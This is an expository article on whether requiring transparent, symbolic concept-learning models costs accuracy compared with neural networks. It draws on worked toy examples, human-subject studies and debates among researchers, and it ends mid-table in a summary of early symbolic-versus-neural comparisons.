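# Transparency and accuracy in concept learning: do symbolic representations cost performance?

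## What concept learning is and what the trade-off claim says

Concept learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns from labelled examples what belongs to a category, such as "bird", "spam" or "borrower who will default". Some programs produce a rule, a decision tree or a few lines of code that a person can read, while others produce the weights of a neural network, a long list of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether requiring a readable result reduces accuracy. The answer matters most where predictions affect decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment.

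Formally, a concept is a function that takes any possible case and returns yes or no. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, defines concept learning as inferring such a function from examples of its input and output. In the chapter's running example, a man named Aldo enjoys his water sport on some days but not others. The learner is given four days, each described by six attributes (such as sky, wind and humidity) and labeled with whether Aldo enjoyed his sport, and must predict whether he would enjoy it on any other day. The learner's candidate answer, called a hypothesis, is also a function from cases to yes or no, and it may disagree with the concept on days the learner has not seen.

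A learner is a procedure that takes labelled examples and picks one hypothesis from its description language, which is the set of forms a hypothesis can take. In Aldo's case, the language allows only lists of required values, such as "sunny, with strong wind". Other languages add "or", comparisons between objects, or whole programs. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) surveys models of human concept learning that range from yes/no rules to code. A symbolic learner returns an explicit expression, such as a tree, a rule list or a program. A neural learner returns a set of weights, and the layout of its network determines which functions those weights can express.

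A model is transparent if a specified person can follow how it gets from input to output, as judged by a stated measure. A model that fails that measure is opaque, whatever it is made of.

### A toy concept, learned three ways

Suppose a forager throws away exactly the mushrooms that have a red cap and no ring on the stem. A learner that doesn't know this rule sees six mushrooms, each described by three yes/no features.

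| Mushroom | Red cap | Ring | Grows on wood | Thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | no | no |

The first example is a rule learner that can only join conditions with "and". Mushrooms 1 and 2 differ only in where they grow, and the forager threw away both, so the rule cannot include a condition about wood. The forager kept mushroom 3, which differs from mushroom 1 only in its ring, so the rule must include "no ring". The forager also kept mushroom 4, which differs from mushroom 1 only in its cap, so the rule must include "red cap". The resulting rule is "if red cap and no ring, throw away".

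A tree learner reaches the same result with two tests. The first is whether the cap is red, and the second, which applies only to red caps, is whether there is a ring. Red-capped mushrooms without a ring are thrown away, and all others are kept.

The third learner trains a single weighted unit, the building block of a neural network. The unit gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that a mushroom has, adds a constant, and answers "throw away" when the total is above zero. All the numbers start at zero and the learner runs through the table in order. After a wrong "keep" it adds 1 to the constant and to the weight of every feature the mushroom has; after a wrong "throw away" it subtracts 1 from the same numbers. Eight corrections later the unit gets all six mushrooms right, with the constant back at zero:

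score = 1 × (red cap) − 3 × (ring) + 0 × (grows on wood)

The rule, the tree and the unit are the same function, because they agree on all eight mushrooms that three yes/no features allow. They differ in what a reader can learn from them. If the learner sees mushroom 2 before mushroom 1, the same procedure ends with weights of 2, −3 and −1. That unit also agrees with the forager on every possible mushroom, but it gives a nonzero weight to growing on wood, which is irrelevant to the concept. Someone who read the weights as the forager's reasons would wrongly conclude that the forager considers whether a mushroom grows on wood.

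Even so, a person can check a unit of this size by hand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, counts a single such unit among the models that a human can think through as a whole. But a modern network chains an enormous number of units in layers, with each layer's output becoming the next layer's input. At that scale, no one can state what a single weight means.

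### Test cases, bias and noise

The six mushrooms in the table are the training set. The two possible mushrooms missing from it can serve as the test set. Both have a ring; one has a red cap and does not grow on wood, and the other has no red cap and grows on wood. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on cases that the learner did not use in training, and all three results score two out of two. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that researchers usually split one pool of examples at random into a training part and a test part. Holding cases back matters because a learner that merely stored the table would get every case in it right but have no answer for any other mushroom.

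To classify cases it has not seen, a learner needs assumptions beyond its examples. These assumptions are called its inductive bias. Eight possible mushrooms allow 2⁸ = 256 different concepts. The six examples eliminate all but four, and for each unseen mushroom, two of the four say yes and two say no. A learner that treated all 256 concepts as equally plausible could therefore only guess. A learner that assumes the concept can be expressed in the "and" language has only 28 to consider, and just one of those fits the examples. Aldo's case shows the same thing on a larger scale. The 96 possible days allow 2⁹⁶ concepts, of which the chapter's language can express 973.

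A bias helps only when it suits the concept. If the forager had thrown away mushrooms with a red cap or a ring but not both, no list of required values would have matched the rule. A single weighted unit would also have failed, whatever its weights, because if each feature alone pushes the score above zero and the absence of both does not, the two together must push it above zero as well. A small tree can represent the rule easily. Neural learners therefore have an inductive bias too, and it can be more restrictive than a symbolic learner's. A bias can also favour some hypotheses without ruling out the others, as in many of the program-learning models in Parab's survey, which favour shorter expressions over longer ones.

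Noise is anything that prevents the recorded features from determining the label. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, uses the word for the effect of unmeasured variables. If the forager also went by smell, two mushrooms with the same three recorded features could get different labels, and no function of those features could be right about both. Labelling mistakes have a similar effect. Noise therefore limits test accuracy, and the limit is the same for every learner that works from the same features.

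### Three versions of the trade-off claim

The dispute is about the accuracy gap, which is the test accuracy of the best opaque model minus that of the best transparent model on the same problem. Breiman gave the best-known statement of the view that this gap exists: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the old principle that simpler explanations are better. The quoted sentence can mean at least three things.

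It can mean that no accurate transparent model exists for the problem. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give this version an exact form without having to define interpretability. Let H be the set of all models under consideration, H_I the subset that some judge accepts as interpretable, and R(h) the probability that model h misclassifies a new case. Every member of H_I is also a member of H, so

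min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I.

The best interpretable model can never be more accurate than the best model overall, and the difference between them is the accuracy lost by requiring transparency. The inequality doesn't determine whether this difference is large, small or zero. In the mushroom example it is zero. The inequality also doesn't determine how well a learner with limited data will do, since a smaller set of models can protect it from overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in the training examples. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) likewise says that the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

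A common argument for this version starts from expressivity, the range of functions that a kind of model can represent. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) argues that interpretable models give up some of this range in order to be readable. That is a fair comparison between kinds of model, but it does not settle whether there is a trade-off on any single problem, because the concept to be learned may lie well within the narrower range. A tree over yes/no features can even express every concept over those features if it is allowed a leaf for every possible case, which means about a million leaves for 20 features. For such problems an accurate tree always exists, so whether there is a trade-off depends on how large a tree can be and still count as transparent.

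Breiman's sentence can also mean that an accurate transparent model exists but is too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook case, concepts that consist of three "and" clauses joined by "or", such as (red cap and no ring) or (spots and a bitter smell) or (white gills and growth on wood). Any such concept has a short, perfectly accurate formula by construction. But no algorithm can reliably find such a formula in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which few theorists expect.

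A learner can avoid this problem by accepting a longer formula. Multiplying out the three clauses, as in school algebra, gives a long chain of conditions joined by "and". Each condition has the form "A or B or C", with one part from each clause. With n features there are (2n)³ possible conditions, or 64,000 for 20 features. The learner can start with all of them and remove every one that fails on a positive example. This is fast, and the remaining conditions classify well once there are enough examples, but there may be a great many of them, even though a short formula certainly exists.

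Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, separate the question of whether a simple, accurate model exists from the task of finding it, for the same reason. They look for conditions under which one can prove that such a model exists before searching for it, and they point out that finding the best sparse tree or rule list can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this distinction to challenge Breiman, who had graded decision trees "A+" for interpretability and "B" for prediction. The trees he graded came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that uses rules of thumb for splitting and pruning and does not optimise the tree as a whole, so it may have missed a better tree of the same size.

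The last reading of the trade-off claim is that a symbolic learner finds an accurate model, but one too large for people to follow. Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and trees are not interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* likewise holds that a person cannot keep a rule system in mind if it has too many rules. Such a model is opaque even though its form is readable. How many rules are too many depends on the reader and the measure used.

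Evidence for one of these versions is not evidence for the others. When a tree algorithm loses to a neural network, there may still be a better tree that the algorithm did not find. Proving that a small, accurate rule list exists does not produce the list. And if doctors cannot follow a list of 400 rules, a list of ten might still have been just as accurate. The practical responses also differ, because more computing time or a better algorithm may fix a failed search but cannot produce a model that does not exist.

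### The two camps

Some researchers, including Breiman, hold that gaining accuracy means giving up transparency. Breiman advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary against attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks part by part, is a recent statement of this view. It argues that if a paragraph could capture what a terabyte-sized model does, the model need not have been so large. It also quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules existed for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Hinton infers that no such rules exist because nobody has found them. The inference is stronger than in the case of CART, since many people looked for such rules for a long time, but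 their failure does not prove that none exist.

The other camp holds that transparency usually doesn't reduce accuracy. Its most prominent member is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She criticizes a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows learning methods trading explainability against performance. She objects that the chart wasn't based on data and that its axes had no units. She also argues that when the Rashomon set, the collection of all models in a class whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best, is large, it probably contains some simple models.

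Rudin denies only that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She allows that some high-stakes application might require a complete black box, but reports that she has not met one. In the later essay, she links the Rashomon argument to noisy problems and grants that very complex networks dominate in computer vision and language, where the input largely fixes the label. Researchers still disagree about the trade-off. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano write that greater accuracy often meant less interpretability, but that some researchers think this is a myth. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious and reports that, according to sceptics, it rarely shows up in practice, partly because there is no agreed, objective way to measure interpretability.

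## Deciding what counts as transparent and what counts as accurate

The lack of an agreed measure of interpretability is also a practical problem. Before training anything, anyone comparing transparent models with opaque ones has to choose a measure of transparency to sort the models into the two groups and a measure of accuracy to identify the best model in each. A different choice can make the gap between the groups disappear.

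### Three meanings of transparency

Lipton separates three properties that people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The third property, algorithmic transparency, applies to the learning algorithm rather than the finished model. For example, training provably converges to a unique solution for linear models, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

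Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency each leave something out. Whether a model is simulatable depends on whether a person has to trace one prediction or the whole model. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests for any one case, so a reader can follow a single prediction without grasping the whole tree. A person can also carry out a calculation correctly without knowing what any number in it means. Decomposability rules this out by requiring an explanation of each part, but that explanation can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. With algorithmic transparency, a user knows that retraining will behave predictably, but the resulting model may still have 50,000 weights.

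The properties can also conflict. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, which people understand. To match their accuracy, linear models often need hand-engineered features, which a reader may not understand. The linear model is then more algorithmically transparent than the network but less decomposable. Lipton concludes that anyone making a claim about interpretability should first choose a specific definition of it.

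### Counting parts

The simplest way to measure transparency is to count a model's parts, such as the leaves of a tree, the rules in a list, the nonzero weights in a linear model, or the literals in a formula (single conditions such as "no ring"). Anyone can reproduce such a count, and a learning algorithm can keep it low during training. But the counts are hard to compare when two models have different kinds of parts.

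Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, explains why these counts do not convert into one another. A linear model computes

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are the features, the w's their weights and β a constant. People grasp it through the form of this sum. Each feature makes its own contribution, and a given change in a feature has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A regression tree computes

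f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ),

where the Rᵢ are the regions into which the tree divides the possible cases, cᵢ is the prediction for region i, and I is 1 if the case lies in that region and 0 otherwise. People grasp a tree through its division into regions, starting from the whole and working down. What happens in one region tells them nothing about the next.

Räz looks for a mathematical property that makes both kinds of model readable and finds none. Small trees are in general not linear, continuous or monotone, and the only functions that both families share are constants. So there is no fact about how many leaves equal one weight. The same problem arises in MARS, which builds models with elements of both kinds. It selects its final model using a penalty with one term for variables and another for splits, and Räz notes that no theory determines how to balance the two.

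A count also treats all parts as equally hard to understand. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* with short logic programs that define family relations. They measure a program's size by counting its symbols and variables. Defining "great-grandparent" in terms of "father" and "mother" takes eight rules and 96 symbols, and adding a helper relation that means "parent" cuts this to three rules and 24 symbols. Defining "ancestor" takes 30 symbols without the helper and 27 with it. But the definition of "ancestor" is recursive, meaning it refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. When 78 students answered seven questions about each program, they got about 6.2 right on average for "great-grandparent" and about 4.2 for "ancestor". Everyone saw "ancestor" last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

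### Asking people to use the model

The alternative to counting is to give people the model and test how well they can use it. Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program, for a given group of people, as the average accuracy with which they classify new cases after studying it briefly. This makes transparency a number between 0 and 1, like test accuracy. It also allows a test that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988, called "ultra-strong" machine learning. A learner passes if people who are given the model it learned do better on new cases than people who study only the training examples.

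For this test they disguised the "grandparent" relation as a problem in an invented branch of chemistry, so that participants would not recognise it. Participants could not work out the relation from the examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition found by Metagol, a program that learns logical rules. This shows that people can learn something from a learned symbolic model that they would have missed on their own, at least when the definition is as short as this one.

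*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* reported only a benefit, but the later *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), which used simple games, found that a learned theory can also make people perform worse. This happened when the space of possible theories was too large for people to search and the theory offered no shortcut for applying it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) calls the zone between these limits the cognitive window. A theory outside this window may be explicit but still useless or harmful to its readers.

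In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) ran two surveys, each with 168 participants who might plausibly use such models at work. School staff worked with models that predict which Portuguese students will fail, and people from the real-estate trade worked with models that predict which houses in King County, Washington, will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest, which combines many trees. Some of the black boxes came with SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Participants had to predict each model's output for one student or house and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

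Neither task showed a significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models. The p-values were 0.30 in both surveys for predicting the output, and 0.09 and 0.11 for naming the feature. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. The tree diagrams seem to have misled people, many of whom picked a feature from the top or the bottom of the tree even though the instructions gave the true importance of each one. In the housing survey, 76 people saw the tree, and 74 of them chose one of three features, which were picked by 30, 24 and 20 people. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the same feature.

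This is weaker evidence for black boxes than it may seem. Every group saw a summary of how important each feature was to the model overall, and the groups with an interpretable model also saw a diagram or formula. The survey therefore didn't test a black box on its own. Each person also made only one prediction per model, with two possible answers, so the survey could easily miss a real difference. Bell and colleagues add that some participants misread the question about the most important feature.

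In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) controlled what people saw more tightly. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The predictions were nearly always the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

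In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs (p = 0.5), although following the predictions would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the error less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

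The likely cause was information overload. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, participants saw a note that certain apartments were unusual, and the clear model's disadvantage nearly disappeared. So the harm came from showing the weights when they distracted people from the apartment, and a better interface could prevent it. The experiments also show that doing well on one human test does not mean doing well on another. People predicted the two-feature clear model's output best, but this did not help them catch its errors.

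Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, doubt that we can learn much about real use from such studies. The participants are rarely experts and have no real stake in the answers. They are also seeing the model for the first time, so the overload may wear off with practice. If several careful reviews of realistic studies found no benefit from interpretability, Grote and Buchholz would accept that there is nothing to trade accuracy for. They think the current evidence falls far short of that.

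A newer approach measures understanding one feature at a time. In *Improving Explanations*, volunteers rated how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on customers who leave a phone company and one on bodily signs of smoking. The researchers chose the ten features most useful for prediction, then compared a model built on the five that people understood best with one built on the five most useful. They report that accuracy stayed high. But the volunteers judged their own understanding, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the new explanations help anyone.

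### Whether the labels do the work

In the Alignment Forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth challenges the idea that symbolic models are readable at all. Wentworth considers a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram looks easy to understand mostly because of the words "rain" and "sprinkler". The mathematics does not depend on these words, and the same diagram could describe something else. On this view, interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, which, without labels, is as hard for a node in a diagram as for a neuron in a network.

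The argument can be tested on a smaller version with three nodes. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sprinkler runs on 30%, independently of the rain, and the pavement is wet whenever at least one of them happens. The pavement is then wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of days. Someone who finds it wet should put the chance of rain at 0.20/0.44, or about 45%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

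If we rename the nodes A, B and C, all the numbers stay the same, and a reader can still work out that learning B makes A less likely once C is known. The model is the same size and just as simulatable, but it is no longer decomposable, because the reader cannot say what A is, whether anyone could switch B off, or whether the model leaves out another cause of C. Swapping the labels is worse than removing them, because if "rain" and "sprinkler" trade places, the reader will believe that it rains on 30% of days, and nothing in the model reveals the mistake.

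So Wentworth is right that the labels connect the nodes to the world. But if all three nodes are columns in a weather record, their names come from the people who took the measurements, and anyone can restore them by looking up the columns. Most comparisons on tables of data are like this. The argument is stronger for parts that a learner invents, such as the "parent" helper in the family programs, because nobody has measured those and someone has to guess what they mean.

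Muggleton and colleagues gave some students programs in which "father" and "mother" had become q1 and q2 and the people in the family tree had become two-letter codes. Most of these students still described the programs in family terms, although a few wrote things like "X and Y are connected via an internode". Many readers could therefore recover the meaning from the structure alone, but the programs were tiny and about a familiar subject, and the students had warmed up on an example about siblings. The researchers still conclude that anonymous symbols affected comprehension. Students who named a program correctly also answered more questions about it correctly. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 correct answers out of 7, against 3.08 for those who named it wrongly, though some of that difference may reflect ability.

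A guessed label can be checked. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define a model m as interpretable to a user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x,

where τ translates the model's symbols into the user's terms and h is the user's own reasoning. In other words, running the model and translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and reasoning about it. A translation is sound only if the symbol and the word apply to the same objects. To check "sprinkler", one would compare node B with a record of when the sprinkler ran, and the same check works for a unit inside a neural network that supposedly stands for a named concept. A complete check is rarely possible. An image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels already allows 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, about 10³⁰, so in practice people test a sample or reduce the input to a few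 concepts first.

The replies to Wentworth's post mostly accept the point about labels but dispute the conclusion. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objects that the number of unlabelled parts matters. He accepts that deep learning is less interpretable if it needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem that another method solves with five. If the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion, he argues, neither model is interpretable and the comparison is misleading. Another commenter says the difference depends on how far people design a system's parts for jobs they understand, instead of optimising the whole system end to end. Wentworth agrees that this makes a difference of degree but maintains that the central problem is the same for both kinds of model. A further reply attributes the problem to learning, since people can build a readable network by choosing each neuron's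 meaning in advance. It adds that the diagrams that seem clear are clear because people drew them by hand.

A commenter who works on probabilistic programming defends learned code in particular, arguing that the programs learners write today tend to have readable structure because people designed the programming language around meaningful parts. The commenter also cites the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software as large symbolic models that no single person fully understands but that are still far more interpretable than learned networks. These examples are weak because human programmers wrote the software and named its parts as they went. Byrnes doubts that small learned programs would stay readable if they grew a billion times more complicated.

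When comparing learners, researchers should not count the names of a model's parts as transparency until someone has checked them. They can report how many parts the learner invented and test readers on the model with those parts unnamed.

### Kinds of accuracy

"Accuracy" is less ambiguous than "transparency", but it covers several measures, which can rank the same models differently. The default is accuracy on test cases from the same source as the training examples. This measure treats all errors alike and can be high even when a model has learned nothing. In the school data that Bell and colleagues used, a dummy classifier that learns nothing was right 77% of the time, so real models could differ only over a range much smaller than 0 to 100%.

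When a model is used to decide who comes first, the quality of its ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Where resources are limited, only the top of the ranking matters. Bell and colleagues assumed that a school can tutor a quarter of its students and that tax assessors can inspect a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision in the top quarter, the share of true positives among the 25% of cases with the highest scores. The table shows the best score among models of each type.

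| Measure | School: black box | School: interpretable | Houses: black box | Houses: interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

On the housing data, the gap between black-box and interpretable models is one point in test accuracy and seven points in precision in the top quarter, but the interpretable models are ahead on AUC. A researcher could support either side by reporting only one of these measures. The seven-point gap comes from XGBoost, which the survey participants never saw. The random forest they did see scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree. Bell and colleagues suggest that black boxes can be both the most accurate and the most explainable, but this combines the accuracy of one model with the explainability of another.

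Calibration is separate from accuracy and ranking. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often cases turn out positive, so that about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% chance are positive. A model that gives every positive case 51% and every negative case 49% has perfect test accuracy and a perfect ranking, but it is badly calibrated. Conversely, a model that gives every case the overall share of positives is calibrated but useless for ranking. Measuring ranking or calibration requires a score for each case, and a bare rule produces only yes or no. A tree can use the share of positives in each leaf as its score, but a tree with five leaves has at most five different scores, so many cases are tied. Because of these ties, a small tree can do worse than a network on ranking even when its yes/no answers are as good.

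All of these measures usually depend on the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave lower risk to those with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. The model's predictions for these patients would therefore count as accurate on an ordinary test set. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, asthma patients would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and the predictions would become wrong. Measuring accuracy on data from another hospital or a later year can reveal some of these problems, but not one that appears only after the model is in use.

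People can also cause a shift by reacting to the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't improve their ability to repay. Transparency may make this easier, since a person who can read a model can see which features to change.

### When a gap is a genuine trade-off

Even when both measures are fixed, a gap may not be a trade-off. Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for one. First, the two aims must conflict, so that no available model satisfies both. Second, the choice must be hard, with each option better in some important respect and neither better overall. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general. By contrast, they note, there is a mathematical proof that no model can satisfy certain measures of fairness all at once. One reason for the difference is that accuracy has a precise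 definition while interpretability depends on context.

The first condition fails when a transparent model is as accurate as the best opaque one, which Grote and Buchholz think is realistic for tables with meaningful features. The second fails when one aim clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its users want the most accurate prediction and can check it by experiment, so giving up interpretability is an easy choice for now. A conflict may also be temporary, because researchers can study an opaque model and later build a simpler one that does nearly as well. Grote and Buchholz concede that nobody has yet done this for AlphaFold.

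Medicine is harder, because a wrong diagnosis does harm and doctors need to know when to distrust a prediction. Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, puts accuracy first. In a 2019 article, he accepted that the most powerful methods gain accuracy at the expense of transparency, but argued that this is often acceptable in medicine, where doctors already use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. On this view, patients need evidence that the predictions are right. Lipton similarly worries that transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back better health care later. Rudin, who thinks it is rarely necessary to choose between transparency and accuracy, holds that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read.

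Much of this dispute is about facts. If the gap is zero, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque model. If there is a gap, its importance depends on the consequences of the errors. In the housing example, seven more percentage points of precision would direct about 380 more of roughly 5,400 inspections to houses in the target group. That is useful to a tax office, and a similar gain in cancer screening would matter far more. The asthma case complicates London's position, however, because the model was accurate on past patients but that accuracy was a poor guide to its use. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed the problem before anyone relied on it.

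This suggests measuring the accuracy of the doctor and the model together, since a slightly less accurate model could lead to better decisions if people can correct it. Grote and Buchholz mention this possibility but doubt there is enough evidence for it. In the first apartment experiment, people with a clear model estimated typical prices no better than people with a black-box model.

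## Choosing the features and the language in which concepts are written

Anyone comparing a symbolic learner with another learner must choose the features both receive and the language in which the symbolic learner expresses concepts. Either choice alone can produce an accuracy gap. A concept that takes one line in one language may take hundreds in another, and a symbolic learner that has to find the long version will probably be less accurate than a network. The language causes that gap, and another symbolic language might remove it.

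### One concept in several languages

An m-of-n concept holds when at least m of n listed features are present. For example, each case might have ten yes/no features, and the concept might require at least five of them. A doctor's checklist that requires five of nine symptoms has the same form.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time. It can stop with "yes" after five present features, and with "no" after six absent ones, because at most four can then be present. Every path to a "yes" leaf therefore ends with the fifth present feature, and before it come four present features and anywhere from zero to five absent ones. Four present and j absent features can come in C(4 + j, 4) orders, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Adding these up for j = 0 to 5 gives

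1 + 5 + 15 + 35 + 70 + 126 = 252 "yes" leaves.

A path to a "no" leaf ends with the sixth absent feature, after five absent features and zero to four present ones, which gives

1 + 6 + 21 + 56 + 126 = 210 "no" leaves.

The tree has 462 leaves, and no order of testing the features gives fewer. If a case has exactly five features present, removing any one of them would change the answer, so its path must test all five. Cases with different sets of five therefore end at different leaves, and there are C(10, 5) = 252 such sets, so the tree needs at least 252 "yes" leaves. The same argument for cases with exactly six features absent gives at least C(10, 6) = 210 "no" leaves.

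A list of and-rules that each answer "yes" has the same problem. It needs one rule for every set of five features, or 252 rules with 1,260 conditions between them. A single network unit needs only ten equal weights and a constant:

score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ − 4.5,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and the answer is "yes" when the score is above zero. In English, the concept is "at least five of the ten".

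Limiting the tree's size makes it less accurate than the network unit. Suppose that all 1,024 possible cases are equally likely and that a tree counts as transparent only if it tests at most five features in any one case. The best such tree is right 75% of the time, compared with 62% for always answering "yes" and 100% for the network unit. A symbolic learner that could express "at least m of these features" would match the network unit's accuracy, and its model would be easier to read than the tree. A researcher who compared only the tree and the network unit might therefore wrongly blame transparency for the 25-point gap.

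Allowing m-of-n rules adds little to the learner's search and keeps its inductive bias strong. Over ten features, without negations, there are 1,024 lists of required features and about 5,100 m-of-n concepts, out of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts.

Trees can also count by voting. If nine trees each test a different one of nine features, their majority vote gives exactly "at least five of nine". *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) shows that fewer trees, n − 2c, are enough for an odd number n of features, but the largest tree may then need on the order of nᶜ⁺¹ nodes. The forest of nine one-test trees is easy to read, even though researchers usually class forests as black boxes.

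A reader who wants to understand only one decision may not need a small model. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, call a model interpretable if a few features are always enough to determine its answer. If the concept is "at least five of nine features are present", any five present features determine a "yes" and any five absent ones a "no". But every decision tree for this concept must sometimes test all nine, because when the tested features alternate between present and absent, the ninth determines the answer. Cooper and colleagues prove that if k features are always enough, the concept can be written with at most kᵏ and-rules joined by "or", however many features there are. This limit is 27 rules for k = 3 but 3,125 for k = 5. They also designed a language of such rules that was competitive with decision trees on various data sets.

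Other concepts are hard for networks to represent. A single unit cannot express "an even number of the ten features is present", although a tree needs all 1,024 leaves for it. A tree can capture a box, such as "age between 50 and 60 and blood pressure between 120 and 140", with four tests. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies how large the weights of a network with one hidden layer must be in total to represent a box. No finite total is enough to reproduce the jump from 0 to 1 at the box's edge exactly. One way of smoothing the edge makes the total finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features. A finite total is also enough if the score only has to be above a threshold inside the box and below it outside. A network can thus match a tree's yes/no answers with much smaller weights than it needs to match the tree's output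 as a score, which matters when a comparison measures calibration.

### The first comparisons on real data

Researchers began to test symbolic and neural learners on the same data in 1989, when three papers comparing them appeared at one conference. One of these, *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms* (Mooney, Shavlik and colleagues, 1989), reported that both kinds of learner were about equally accurate. The fuller version, *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms* (Shavlik, Mooney and Towell, 1991), became a model for later comparisons.

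The researchers compared three learners. ID3 builds a decision tree by repeatedly choosing the most informative feature to test. The perceptron trains a single weighted unit for each category, much like the unit in the mushroom example. Backpropagation trains a network with a hidden layer between inputs and outputs by passing errors back from the outputs. The data covered soybean diseases, chess endgames, hearing disorders, heart disease and the pronunciation of English letters. They split the data at random ten times, each time training on two-thirds of the examples in every category and testing on the rest. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent; the pronunciation row covers only the letter "a".

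| Data set | ID3 | Perceptron | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 89.0 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| Chess endgames | 97.0 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Hearing disorders | 75.5 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Heart disease | 71.2 | 60.5 | 80.6 |
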